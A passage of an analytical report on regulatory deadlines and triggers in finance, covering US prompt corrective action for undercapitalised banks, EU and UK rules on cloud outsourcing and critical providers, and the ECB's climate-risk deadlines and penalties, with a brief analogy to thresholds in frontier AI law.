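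| 31 March 2027 | The quarter ends. While preparing the accounts in late April, the bank writes off $20 million, which cuts the ratio to 3.6%. |
| 30 April 2027 | The quarterly report is due. The bank is now undercapitalised and the limits on growth apply at once. |
| 14 June 2027 | The restoration plan is due. |
| 30 July 2027 | The next report is due and shows 2.6%. The bank is significantly undercapitalised. |
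| 13 August 2027 | The supervisor's decision on the plan is due. |
| 30 October 2027 | The next report is due and shows 1.8%. The bank is critically undercapitalised. |
| 28 January 2028 | The supervisor must have appointed a receiver or conservator, or justified another course. |

The first duty starts more than six months after the developers stopped paying the bank, and the last deadline comes about nine months after that. The bank also drops to a lower capital category before the supervisor has to decide on its plan for getting out of the previous one.

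Supervisors still use the system. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve applied it to Small Business Bank in Kansas, its third enforcement action there since 2023 (Campbell 2026, *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'*). In September the FDIC said that Oklahoma's Old Glory Bank, which had struggled to make a profit, had not responded to an earlier warning about its capital (Berry 2026, *Old Glory Bank is 'severely undercapitalized,' FDIC says*).

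### The first severe test

American banks did well in the years after 1991, and none failed between June 2004 and January 2007. The financial crisis followed, and GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest capital categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, many through mergers, and only 30 had recovered.

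All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first entering the process, with a median loss of 29.1 per cent. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points of assets, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and GAO's report in 2011, costing the fund almost $60 billion.

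These large losses cast doubt on the ratio itself. The law is meant to close a bank while its equity is still about 2 per cent of its assets. If the books were right, selling the assets at that point should nearly cover the debts. A median loss of more than a quarter of assets means that the loans were on the books at far more than the FDIC could recover, partly because it was selling them in a crisis.

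Many banks also fell too fast for a staged process. Nearly half of the failures came after two quarters or fewer in the lower capital categories, and 108 of the 270 banks skipped the first of those categories and entered at one of the bottom two.

The Federal Reserve objected that troubled banks could not recover in those years because capital was scarce, so their failure to recover was weak evidence about the process itself. GAO answered that the system matters most in periods of distress. That seems right for a rule that protects an insurance fund, since most claims arrive in a crisis. But FDIC officials said that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the triggers, and GAO's 569 banks do not include any that avoided the triggers this way. The study therefore shows that the process did little for banks already in it, but does not measure how many banks it kept from reaching the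 triggers.

### Capital as a lagging indicator

Capital is a lagging indicator, which means it moves only after the condition it is supposed to reveal has changed. A loan can go bad well before the bank records the loss, and managers are rarely quick to record it. At the end of 2007, loans in serious arrears and repossessed property made up 3.18 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, against 1 per cent at healthy ones. Only 16 banks in the country were undercapitalised that quarter, compared with 222 two years later.

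GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that 82.5 per cent had been on a supervisor's watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action outside the capital process until the last 180 days before failure. For later failures that share fell to about 22 per cent. Congress had limited supervisors' freedom to delay action only for banks below the capital thresholds, and many supervisors waited while banks were still above them.

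Silicon Valley Bank in California failed before its capital ratios had fallen far enough to start any of the statutory deadlines. The bank had taken large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, much as the savings institutions' mortgages had forty years earlier. Accounting rules let the bank carry most of them at cost because it planned to hold them until they matured, so the loss barely affected its capital ratios. It still met the top capital category shortly before it failed. In March 2023 it announced a loss on bonds it had sold, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and regulators closed it the next morning. A plan due within 45 days would not have helped in a run that took two days.

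Other measures had changed years earlier. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 per cent between 2019 and 2021, against a median of 33 per cent at 19 similar banks. Its supervisors were also slow to act. In a preliminary review, GAO reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rated the bank satisfactory until 2022, downgraded it that June and began work on an enforcement action in August. It had not finished the action when the bank failed seven months later. GAO put the combined cost of this failure and Signature Bank's in the same month at an estimated $22.5 billion.

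A trigger cannot take effect before its indicator moves. In the Alder County example, the loss takes about six months to reach the ratio, and the report is due a month after that. A supervisor could shorten the second delay by asking for monthly reports, but the first would remain because it depends on what the ratio measures. Compute and capability thresholds in frontier AI law would also take effect late if a model became dangerous before the chosen measure showed it.

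### What a late trigger is still good for, and the search for an earlier one

Even a late trigger limits how long a supervisor can wait. Regulators told GAO in 2011 that the 90-day rule helped state authorities close banks despite heavy pressure to keep them open. They said it also gave the FDIC time to find buyers, who bid more when they could inspect the books first, and that the process served as a backstop when a bank contested another order. These are the regulators' own accounts, but they fit the law's purpose. Under the present rules, supervisors cannot quietly leave a bank open for years after its reported capital is gone, as some did in the 1980s.

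One improvement would be to add an indicator that worsens before a bank's capital ratio falls. GAO surveyed 29 specialists from regulators, research and industry, and 23 wanted to change the system. The three most popular options were to set higher thresholds for banks with riskier business, to raise the thresholds for all banks, and to add a second trigger. Of the 28 who gave a view on a trigger based on the quality of a bank's loans, 26 thought it would help.

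Earlier indicators give more false alarms. In GAO's statistical model, the typical bank had about a 2.8 per cent chance of failing within a year, and a bank whose bad loans were one standard deviation higher had a 7.8 per cent chance. More than nine in ten such banks would have survived the year, so a trigger at that level would burden many that could have recovered by themselves. A combined measure did better. Using data from early 2008, it put the chance of failure at about 20 per cent for banks that later failed without ever triggering the capital rules, and about 3 per cent for healthy ones. The FDIC still warned of unintended consequences, and in the 1990s regulators had tried and failed to build a reliable measure of how concentrated a bank's lending was.

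The harm from a false alarm depends on what action it triggers. An unnecessary inspection takes up a few weeks of a sound bank's managers' time, while an unnecessary closure destroys the bank. A supervisor could therefore use an early, unreliable indicator to trigger mild duties and reserve harsh ones for a fall in the capital ratio. In a 2024 report, GAO went further and asked Congress to consider requiring early and forceful action based on triggers unrelated to capital. By February 2026, Congress had not acted.

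Recent changes have mostly loosened these rules. Until 2026, a bank owned by one of the largest American groups needed a supplementary leverage ratio of at least 6 per cent to be classed as well capitalised. This ratio also counts commitments off the balance sheet. The OCC's *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025) describes a rule, in force since 1 April 2026, that replaces this requirement with a buffer of at most 1 percentage point above a 3 per cent minimum. A bank whose ratio falls within the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

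The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025) says the buffer is expected to serve as an "early warning" compared with prompt corrective action. The buffer applies before a bank reaches the 3 per cent minimum, but the first consequence of a falling ratio now comes at 4 per cent or lower, instead of 6. The Federal Reserve's board approved the rule by five votes to two, Banking Dive reported. Governor Lisa Cook, who voted against it, argued that capital held in the bank itself protects the insurance fund.

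Supervisors are also changing how they use their discretion over banks whose capital is still above the thresholds. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes the change as an attempt to rein in warnings and enforcement actions. The change might help if examiners spend less time on paperwork and more on exposures like Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. But the regulators had told GAO that the capital triggers work only if supervisors also use their other powers early and forcefully.

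In September the agencies also let more community banks, perhaps as many as 188, move to an examination every 18 months (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). These banks will still report their capital every quarter, but they calculate it themselves, and banks often don't admit that a loan has gone bad until an examiner visits.

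## Cloud outsourcing: long transition periods while banks moved to a few providers

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software that another company runs in its own data centres. During the 2010s European banks began moving important systems to the cloud, mostly to a few large American companies. Supervisors had no equivalent of the American capital thresholds to trigger a deadline, because no ratio in a bank's accounts shows how much it depends on a cloud provider. They first regulated the contracts between banks and providers, and gained power over the providers themselves only years later.

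### Concentration, audit and exit

A bank may well become safer by closing an ageing data centre and renting computing from a specialist, but it is dangerous for many banks to rent from the same one. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for national bank supervisors, warned of this early. Its *Recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers* (2017) noted that a large supplier can become "a single point of failure" when many institutions rely on it. An individual bank can do little about this, because the sector can end up with a shared weak point even when each bank sensibly picks the most reliable provider.

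A bank remains responsible for work it has outsourced and needs to be able to check it. Cloud providers keep many customers' data on the same machines, so an auditor testing one customer's systems could put another's at risk. The EBA wanted contracts to give banks and their supervisors full access to the provider's premises and an unrestricted right to audit. But it let banks share the cost of an audit with other customers, or rely on outside certificates if they checked what the certificates covered. The recitals of the EU's later law on the subject acknowledge that financial firms often struggled to enforce the audit rights in their contracts.

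Leaving a provider is difficult because a bank must rewrite some of the software it built around that provider's databases and tools. The EBA asked banks to identify alternatives, estimate the staff and time a move would take, and test their exit plans where appropriate. It also wanted contracts to require the provider to help with the move. A bank can't rely on its exit plan if a move would take two years but the provider must help for only six months.

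### The first European dates

The EBA's predecessor issued general outsourcing guidelines in December 2006, when hardly any bank used the cloud. An EBA survey completed in September 2015 found that only 53 per cent of 24 national frameworks had fully adopted them. About half the countries had rules specifically for the cloud, and those rules differed. The EBA thought that uncertainty about the rules was keeping banks out of the cloud, so it intended its 2017 recommendations partly to make moving there easier.

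The European Banking Authority (EBA) published its recommendations on cloud outsourcing on 20 December 2017, and they applied from 1 July 2018, just over six months later. They were supervisory expectations, and a national supervisor could decline to follow them if it gave reasons. Banks were to keep a register of everything they had outsourced to the cloud and tell their supervisor about the important cases.

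In June 2018, before the recommendations began to apply, the EBA proposed replacing them with guidelines covering all types of outsourcing. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* set a start date of 30 June 2019 for new contracts. Banks would revise older contracts at their next scheduled review or renewal, and finish documenting them by 31 December 2020 at the latest. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on EBA Draft Guidelines on Outsourcing Arrangements* (2018), written for associations representing more than 1,700 banks, asked for a start no earlier than January 2020. The EBA partly accommodated this request in the final guidelines, which applied from 30 September 2019. It also extended the deadline for older contracts by a year, to 31 December 2021.

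Even the end-of-2021 deadline was flexible. A bank that had not finished reviewing its contracts for critical functions by then had to tell its supervisor and explain how it would finish the review or leave the provider.

The guidelines were intended to reduce uncertainty, but lawyers also disagreed about whether the extra time applied to cloud contracts, which worried supervisors most. Covington told clients in *New EBA Guidelines on Outsourcing Agreements* (2019) that existing cloud contracts were exempt from the guidelines. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, every cloud arrangement had to comply from 30 September 2019, with no transition. A footnote in the EBA's draft suggests a third reading. It excluded cloud contracts from the extra time for documentation because banks should already have documented them by July 2018.

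### Contract renewal as the start of a clock

Renewal is a sensible time to require new terms because the bank and the provider are already negotiating, the provider could lose the customer, and neither side has to break a valid contract. A bank that asks for audit rights halfway through a contract has much less to offer in return. Renewals also fall on different dates at different banks, so the whole sector doesn't need the same lawyers and the same provider's attention at once.

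The weakness of tying the deadline to contract renewal is that it gives the most time to the longest contracts, which are often the ones a bank would find hardest to leave. The German banks pointed out that the next renewal could be five to ten years away. They also noted that the draft's deadlines were inconsistent. Banks had to complete their registers by a fixed date, but some details, such as the names of subcontractors, might become available only after they renegotiated the contract.

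Some simple arithmetic shows how much depended on the long-stop date. Suppose contracts all run for the same number of years and their renewals are spread evenly over time. Between 30 September 2019 and 31 December 2021 there are two and a quarter years, so the share of old contracts that have not yet come up for renewal by the end is

Share remaining = 1 − 2.25 / length of contract in years

With three-year contracts, 25 per cent remain, compared with 55 per cent for five-year contracts and about 78 per cent for ten-year contracts. Most long contracts are therefore updated because of the long-stop date rather than because they come up for renewal. A bank can delay the update further by extending an old contract early, or by signing one that runs until cancelled, unless the rule counts those as renewals.

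Renewal dates are also unrelated to the risk. A bank can sign a general agreement with a cloud provider, use it to test new software, and three years later run its customer accounts under the same agreement. The bank now depends on the provider far more, but no event has started the compliance period. A better trigger would be the bank moving a critical function to the cloud, though the supervisor would have to rely on the bank to report the move.

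In February 2024, over two years after the long-stop date, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reported that more than a tenth of those banks' outsourcing contracts for critical functions still did not comply with the rules.

### DORA: a single date, and templates that arrived late

The EU replaced much of this guidance with a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Lawmakers adopted it on 14 December 2022 and it entered into force on 16 January 2023, according to Eurlexa's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Article 64, reproduced in Springflod's *Article 64 Entry into force and application*, applies the law from 17 January 2025, which gave firms two years and a day after it entered into force. DORA made no separate exception for old contracts, so banks could no longer wait for a renewal to update them.

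DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. They must manage their technology risks under a documented framework, report major incidents, and test their systems. The more important firms must also let testers imitate a real attacker. Every contract for technology services must describe the service and each side's duties in writing, and contracts for critical functions must also include audit rights and a transition period for leaving. In 2026, the ECB drew on DORA in its response to AI-driven cyberattacks.

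Each firm must also keep a register of all its technology contracts. The three European Supervisory Authorities (the EBA and its EU counterparts for insurance and securities markets) also needed the first set of registers to decide which providers were critical. On 15 November 2024 they asked national supervisors to deliver the registers by 30 April 2025, according to ESMA's *The ESAs announce timeline to collect information* (2024).

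At that point firms had no final template to fill in. The European Commission had sent the draft back in September because it wanted firms to have a choice of codes for identifying their suppliers. Linklaters' *ESAs set timetable for DORA register* reported that the agencies acknowledged the delay but told firms to "anticipate as much as possible". The final version came out in December 2024, a month before DORA applied. The agencies pointed out that drafts had been available since January, but a firm that builds a reporting system from a draft may have to rebuild it. JD Supra's *Countdown to DORA* called the deadline extremely tight. Six weeks after DORA applied, DLA Piper (2025) noted that some of its other detailed rules were still not final. A readiness trigger would have avoided this, but it would also have delayed the designation of providers.

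The agencies arranged a trial run in 2024, in which almost 1,000 firms submitted registers. Only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed every data quality check, according to CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024). Half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so nearly half of all the registers failed five or more. The agencies said the quality was in line with their expectations.

The real registers had problems that automated format checks could not catch. For the 2026 round, the EBA added a second review of the contents in April, after firms had filed in March. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* gives examples of what the EBA would look for, including an identification code with "DUMMY" in the middle and "not applicable" as the name of a technology provider. Such entries can pass an automated check that a field is filled, but they are useless for working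 out how many banks depend on one company.

Supervisors were fairly patient in 2025 but less so a year later. Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting* describes the grace period as over in 2026 and quotes the Irish central bank as saying that firms' work to close gaps "should be substantially complete at this stage". American regulators used almost the same phrase in 1998, and it caused them trouble because they had not defined it.

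Incident reports had similar gaps. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm under DORA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury says about 15 per cent of the major incidents from that year had no final report by the cut-off date, so the agencies left them out of their analysis. The cost figures were especially poor. The first year's data are therefore a weak baseline for judging whether DORA reduces outages.

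### From banks' contracts to the providers themselves

On 18 November 2025 the three agencies named 19 critical providers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, alongside data centre operators, telecommunications companies and financial technology specialists. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the agencies started from the registers. DORA required them to consider how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its financial customers were, how far those customers relied on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

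One agency now leads oversight of each provider. It can demand information, inspect premises, make recommendations and fine a provider that refuses to cooperate. It cannot order a provider to follow a recommendation, but the provider has 60 days to accept it or explain why not. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. Losing the service would hurt the banks at least as much as the provider, and the threat is believable only if the banks' exit plans work.

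Britain had left the EU by then and set its own rules. Its operational resilience rules gave firms until 31 March 2022 to identify their important services and decide how much disruption to each would be tolerable. A bank might decide that customers could manage without transfers for one day but not two. Firms then had three more years, until 31 March 2025, for the expensive work of showing that they could stay within those limits. British supervisors also expected firms to change older outsourcing contracts at the first suitable renewal after March 2022, but set no final deadline.

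Britain created a separate regime for the providers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, called for more direct oversight in 2021. HM Treasury's *Critical third parties* (2022) set out the plan, Parliament granted the powers in 2023, and the detailed rules came into force on 1 January 2025. The Bank, its supervisory arm and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share the oversight. As the FCA's *Critical third parties* explains, the rules bind a provider only once the Treasury has designated it. The Treasury designated nobody until July 2026, so the rules applied to no company for more than eighteen months after they took effect. A final deadline for the first designations would have prevented this.

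In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first four are companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. UK financial regulators began overseeing them on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The four companies must assess themselves every year, and Linklaters expects more designations to follow (*UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026). The committee has since said that the government may need to add specific AI firms as banks use AI more, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

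| Date | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | | First guidance on using the cloud |
| 20 December 2017 | First cloud recommendations published | |
| 1 July 2018 | Cloud recommendations apply | |
| 30 September 2019 | Outsourcing guidelines apply to new contracts | |
| 31 December 2021 | Long-stop date for older contracts | |
| 31 March 2022 | | Firms must have set their limits for disruption |
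| 1 January 2025 | | Rules for critical providers in force, with none designated |
| 17 January 2025 | DORA applies | |
| 31 March 2025 | | Firms must be able to stay within their limits |
| 30 April 2025 | First registers due from national supervisors | |
| 18 November 2025 | 19 providers designated | |
| 13 July 2026 | | Oversight of four providers begins |

The EU made its first designations seven years and eleven months after the first cloud recommendations. In Britain, the first designations came ten years after the first guidance and about five years after the Financial Policy Committee's warning.

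Firms did not wait for the new regime before moving to the cloud. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the share of European businesses with ten or more staff buying cloud services rose from 26 per cent in 2018 to 45 per cent in 2023. Its survey excludes banks, so it shows only the general trend. In British data for 2020, more than 65 per cent of financial firms used the same four providers for cloud infrastructure. The concentration that the regime was meant to oversee therefore existed about six years before oversight began.

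### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Northern Virginia disrupted Amazon Web Services for most of a day. Amazon traced it to an error in the automated system that updates the internet addresses of one of its databases, which many other services relied on. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which belong to one group, had trouble reaching their accounts.

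The rules for banks were all in force by then. DORA had applied for nine months, and the British deadline for staying within tolerable limits on disruption had passed in March. Both sets of rules require a bank to plan for losing a supplier. A disruption of some hours may well have been within the limits British banks had chosen. Nobody lost deposits, and the financial system was never in danger. The deadlines came in time as far as the duties of individual firms were concerned.

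The EU designated Amazon's cloud business for direct oversight 29 days after the outage, and Britain did so almost nine months after it. Earlier designation might not have prevented the fault, since supervisors are unlikely to find a rare software error that Amazon's own engineers had missed. But it would have required Amazon to keep British regulators informed during the incident, and it might have led somebody to ask beforehand why services in Europe depended on a site in Virginia. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions ran from there even for customers who kept their data elsewhere. A bank's register can list the contract, the provider and the country where the data are stored without showing this kind of dependence.

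### Reasons for going slowly

Banks had good arguments for long transitions. The German committee warned that amending a contract mid-term carries substantial economic risks, because the provider can ask for something in return. It also doubted that banks could force terms on a company the size of Microsoft. If the provider refused, a strict deadline would force the bank to choose between breaking the rules and moving to a supplier that accepted the terms but did worse work. Moving a bank's core systems in a hurry is probably more dangerous than running them for another two years under a contract with weak audit rights.

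Waiting also had a legal benefit. Until 2025, the terms supervisors wanted were mostly guidance, which a provider could treat as the bank's responsibility, not its own. Once DORA made them law, a bank could tell a provider that no financial firm in the EU was allowed to sign without them. Standard clauses, which the German banks had also asked for, helped in the same way.

These arguments support a long lead time for rewriting contracts. They do much less to explain the delay in overseeing the providers, because that oversight did not require banks to renegotiate their contracts. The German committee had itself written in September 2018 that supervisors should be responsible for monitoring the large cloud providers. Supervisors could also already request some of the information, since banks had been supposed to keep registers of their cloud contracts from July 2018 and rate how easily they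 could replace each provider. But the three EU agencies did not collect registers from the whole financial sector until 2025.

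## Climate risk: exploratory stress tests followed by dated requirements

The ECB published guidance on climate risk in 2020, had banks estimate their possible losses in 2022, and then gave each bank a series of deadlines. The first penalties came in 2025 and 2026. The ECB did more of the measuring first than European supervisors had done for cloud computing, where they wrote rules for contracts years before they collected the data that showed which providers mattered most.

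Climate change can cost a bank money in two main ways. Physical risk comes from floods, droughts, heat and rising seas, which can ruin a borrower or reduce the value of a mortgaged house. Transition risk comes from the move to a cleaner economy. A higher carbon tax, for example, may leave a steelworks unable to repay its loans.

### A loan portfolio in a climate stress test

A stress test is an estimate of what a bank would lose if a specified set of bad events happened. The ordinary kind usually assumes a recession. A climate stress test assumes events such as a jump in the price of carbon emissions or a severe flood, and the bank works out what they would do to its borrowers. For each group of loans it calculates

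Expected loss = amount lent × chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default

Suppose an invented bank has lent €2 billion. In a three-year scenario, the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide rises by €100 and floods damage some of the houses it has lent against. One of its borrowers is a cement maker that emits 200,000 tonnes a year. The company's costs rise by €20 million a year, and it recovers half of that by charging its customers more. Its yearly profit before interest falls from €18 million to €8 million, but it owes €9 million in interest. The bank decides that the company is now much more likely to default. After similar work on its other borrowers, it has these figures:

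| Loans to | Amount | Chance of default, normal → scenario | Share lost in a default, normal → scenario | Expected loss, normal → scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy industry | €400m | 3% → 20% | 40% → 50% | €4.8m → €40m |
| Other businesses | €600m | 3% → 4% | 40% → 40% | €7.2m → €9.6m |
| Home buyers | €1,000m | 1% → 1.5% | 20% → 30% | €2m → €4.5m |
| Total | €2,000m | | | €14m → €54.1m |

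The scenario adds about €40 million to the expected loss, equal to 2 per cent of the bank's lending. Heavy industry accounts for €35 million of the increase, although it receives only a fifth of the lending. The first climate exercises did not go on to subtract the losses from the bank's capital, as an ordinary supervisory test would. In an ordinary test, a poor result could lead the supervisor to demand more capital.

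### Why the first exercises set no capital requirement

One reason was poor data. The invented bank may not know how much its cement maker emits, in which case it will use a proxy such as an industry average. If the company really emits 300,000 tonnes, its profit falls to €3 million instead of €8 million. If the bank has made the same mistake throughout heavy industry, the true chance of default there might be 40 per cent, which would double the expected loss on those loans to €80 million. According to the ECB's *Main findings* (2022), about 70 per cent of the emissions figures that banks reported in its test relied on proxies. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) reports that banks often didn't know the locations of their corporate customers' buildings, which they need to estimate flood damage.

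The Bank of England's scenarios also covered an unusually long period of 30 years, far longer than most business loans last. The Bank told banks to assume that their loans and investments stayed as they were at the end of 2020. This made the results easier to compare, but it meant they included losses on lending that a sensible bank would have stopped long before.

Finally, nobody had tested the models. When several British firms estimated losses on the same corporate customer, the highest estimate was on average about ten times the lowest. If capital requirements had depended on these figures, the bank with the most optimistic model would have needed the least capital. Banks would then have had a reason to choose low estimates just as supervisors were trying to learn from them, which is probably the best argument for leaving capital requirements out at first.

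The ECB took much the same view of its climate stress test, which PwC's *Banks Must Urgently Step Up Efforts* (2022) described as primarily a joint learning exercise for banks and supervisors. The results fed into the ECB's regular review of each bank only as a qualitative input.

### What the British and European exercises found

The Bank of England's exercise covered the largest British banks and insurers. In its "early action" scenario, governments tightened climate policy gradually from the start. In "late action", they waited ten years and then tightened it abruptly, causing a recession in which British unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. In "no additional action", they introduced no new climate policies, and by the end of the scenario the world was 3.3°C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

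Late action was the worst of the three scenarios for banks. It more than doubled their normal loss rates and cost them about £110 billion extra, some 40 per cent of it in the first five years of the transition. Their climate losses were 30 per cent higher than under early action. With no additional action, banks' loss rates rose by just over 50 per cent, but insurers did worse than in either of the other scenarios. Losses averaged 10 to 15 per cent of annual profits across firms and scenarios. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the costs of the transition without a substantial effect on their capital.

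The ECB ran its test in the first half of 2022. S&P Global (2022) reported that 104 banks took part and 41 of them projected their own loan losses. In the short-term scenarios, a sharp rise in the carbon price together with floods and droughts cost those 41 banks about €70 billion. The French bank Natixis, in *ECB climate stress test unveils shortcomings in climate risk management*, attributed €53 billion of this to the transition and €17 billion to physical damage. Natixis put the banks' total assets at more than €22 trillion, so the loss was about 0.3 per cent of that.

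The more useful findings were about the banks' methods. Around 60 per cent of banks had no framework for climate stress tests, and only 20 per cent considered climate risk when granting loans, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes results of 2022 climate risk stress test*. Yet more than half of banks' income from non-financial companies came from industries with high greenhouse gas emissions. The banks' long-term plans also barely changed between scenarios, which suggests that many had thought little about how they would respond to each.

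### From findings to dates

A second exercise in 2022, the thematic review, looked at how banks identified and managed climate and environmental risks. It covered 186 banks, including smaller ones under national supervisors (ESG Today's *ECB Gives Banks Deadlines to Manage Climate and Environmental Risks* (2022)). It found that 96 per cent of them had blind spots in identifying the risks (FinTech Global's *ECB to set deadlines for banks to manage climate risks* (2022)).

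On 2 November 2022 the ECB (2022) published the review and announced staggered deadlines. Each bank it supervised directly received a letter with its own findings and timetable, within the common limits that Arendt's *ESG in the banking sector* sets out:

| Latest date | What the ECB expected | Time from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Banks have categorised their climate and environmental risks and fully assessed the effect on their business. | about 5 months |
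| End of 2023 | Banks have included these risks in their governance, strategy and risk management. | about 14 months |
| End of 2024 | Banks meet all the remaining expectations, including those on stress tests and on their own calculations of the capital they need. | about 26 months |

The order makes sense, since a bank can't build a strategy around risks it hasn't identified. In the first step, called a materiality assessment, the bank decides which risks are large enough to matter to it.

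The exercises helped the ECB set these dates by showing what each bank lacked, so a bank that already had a sound assessment did not have to spend the first five months on one. They also gave some evidence of how much was feasible. The ECB published good practices it had seen at banks and argued from them that "swift progress is possible". A bank that called a task impossible would have had to explain why it could not do what its competitors had done.

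### Missed dates and daily penalties

The November 2022 dates were supervisory expectations. If a bank missed one, the ECB could issue a binding decision that set a new deadline and provided for periodic penalty payments, which build up for each day the bank remains in breach. The ECB can penalise a bank for doing the work late or not at all, but Jones Day's *ECB Sanctions for Failure to Comply With Climate Stress Tests* (2026) points out that the ECB does not penalise a bank for large losses in a climate stress test.

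In *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks* (2025), Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reported what happened at each stage. For the March 2023 date, the ECB issued binding decisions to 28 banks, roughly a quarter of those it supervises directly, and 22 of the decisions carried possible penalties. For the end of 2023 it issued nine, all to banks that lacked the basic elements. In July 2025, more than six months after the last date, it was still finishing its assessment, and Elderson said only that the number of banks falling short had decreased further. These counts may miss banks that were late but caught up before the ECB acted. The fall from 28 to nine is encouraging, though the two stages had different requirements.

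Two banks then missed the new, binding deadlines for their materiality assessments and had to pay penalties. The ECB announced a penalty for Spain's ABANCA (ECB, 2025) and a much larger one for France's Crédit Agricole (ECB, 2026).

| | ABANCA | Crédit Agricole |
|---|---|---|
| Original date | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Binding decision | 1 December 2023 | 8 February 2024 |
| New deadline | 31 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 |
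| Days late | 65 | 75 |
| Penalty | €187,650 | €7,551,050 |
| Penalty per day late | about €2,900 | about €100,700 |
| Announcement | 10 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 |

The daily amounts differ so much partly because the ECB considers a bank's turnover, along with how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. ABANCA's fine was the first climate-related one that the ECB had disclosed. The bank blamed an error in a 2023 report and said the delay was unrelated to its commitment to sustainability, according to CeFPro Connect. Crédit Agricole expressed "incomprehension" at its penalty, according to *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures*. *Sui rischi climatici la Banca centrale europea inizia a passare dalle parole* (Neri, 2026), a June 2026 overview of the ECB's climate work, mentions only these two fines.

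The penalties covered a small part of the delay. Measured from March 2023, ABANCA was about 14 months late and Crédit Agricole more than 16, but the daily penalties started accruing only at the second deadline. A bank that knew this in advance could treat the first date as a warning. The ECB also announced the amounts about a year and a half after each bank had complied, too late to speed up compliance, and €7.6 million is a small sum for a bank that earns billions of euros a year.

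The threat of penalties may still have worked. Of the 22 banks that faced possible penalties over the first deadline, Elderson said only a "small number" might still have fallen short when the new deadline passed. But the banks also had about another year to do the work, so it's hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

### Britain's plans and America's withdrawal

Britain issued expectations on climate risk in 2019, before the ECB's guide, but did not follow its exercise with dates like the ECB's. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, published revised expectations in *SS5/25* on 3 December 2025. They took effect the same day, with a six-month transition that the PRA said "is not an implementation timeline", in a passage quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Firms had until 3 June 2026 to compare their practices with the expectations and make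 a credible plan for closing the gaps, but the transition set no deadline for closing them (HFW's *PRA publishes its final updated supervisory statement on managing climate related risks*).

The PRA is essentially asking firms for a plan, which suits firms with very different exposures. But firms have had expectations to meet since 2019 and results from an exercise since 2022, so another round of self-assessment is a modest demand. The PRA will also have to judge each plan separately, and a cautious firm has good reason to propose distant dates.

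In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC withdrew their October 2023 principles on climate risk for large banks. They did so on 16 October 2025, with immediate effect, saying that existing standards required banks to manage all their material risks (Federal Reserve (2025)). Bloomberg Government's *Fed, FDIC Withdraw Climate-Related Financial Risk Standards* (2025) reported that the withdrawal followed pressure from President Trump and Republican lawmakers. The agencies had already left the international network in which central banks work on climate risk, according to Banking Dive.

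The principles had lasted two years, less than the 26 months between the ECB's announcement and its last deadline. If the American agencies had attached a similar timetable to them, it would have lapsed before the final date. New officials can cut a long timetable short after any election, especially if its early steps rest on guidance they can cancel in a day.

### Did the exercises understate the risk and delay action?

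Critics could cite the ECB itself, which said that the €70 billion figure "significantly understates" the risk. ESG Today's *ECB Climate Stress Test* (2022) gives the reasons: the scenarios included no economic downturn, the data were thin, and the figure covered only some of the banks. In the ordinary stress test a year earlier, 50 banks had projected losses of almost €400 billion, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking* (2022). That is about €8 billion a bank, against €1.7 billion in the climate test. A director who saw only those two figures might reasonably have put off dealing with climate change.

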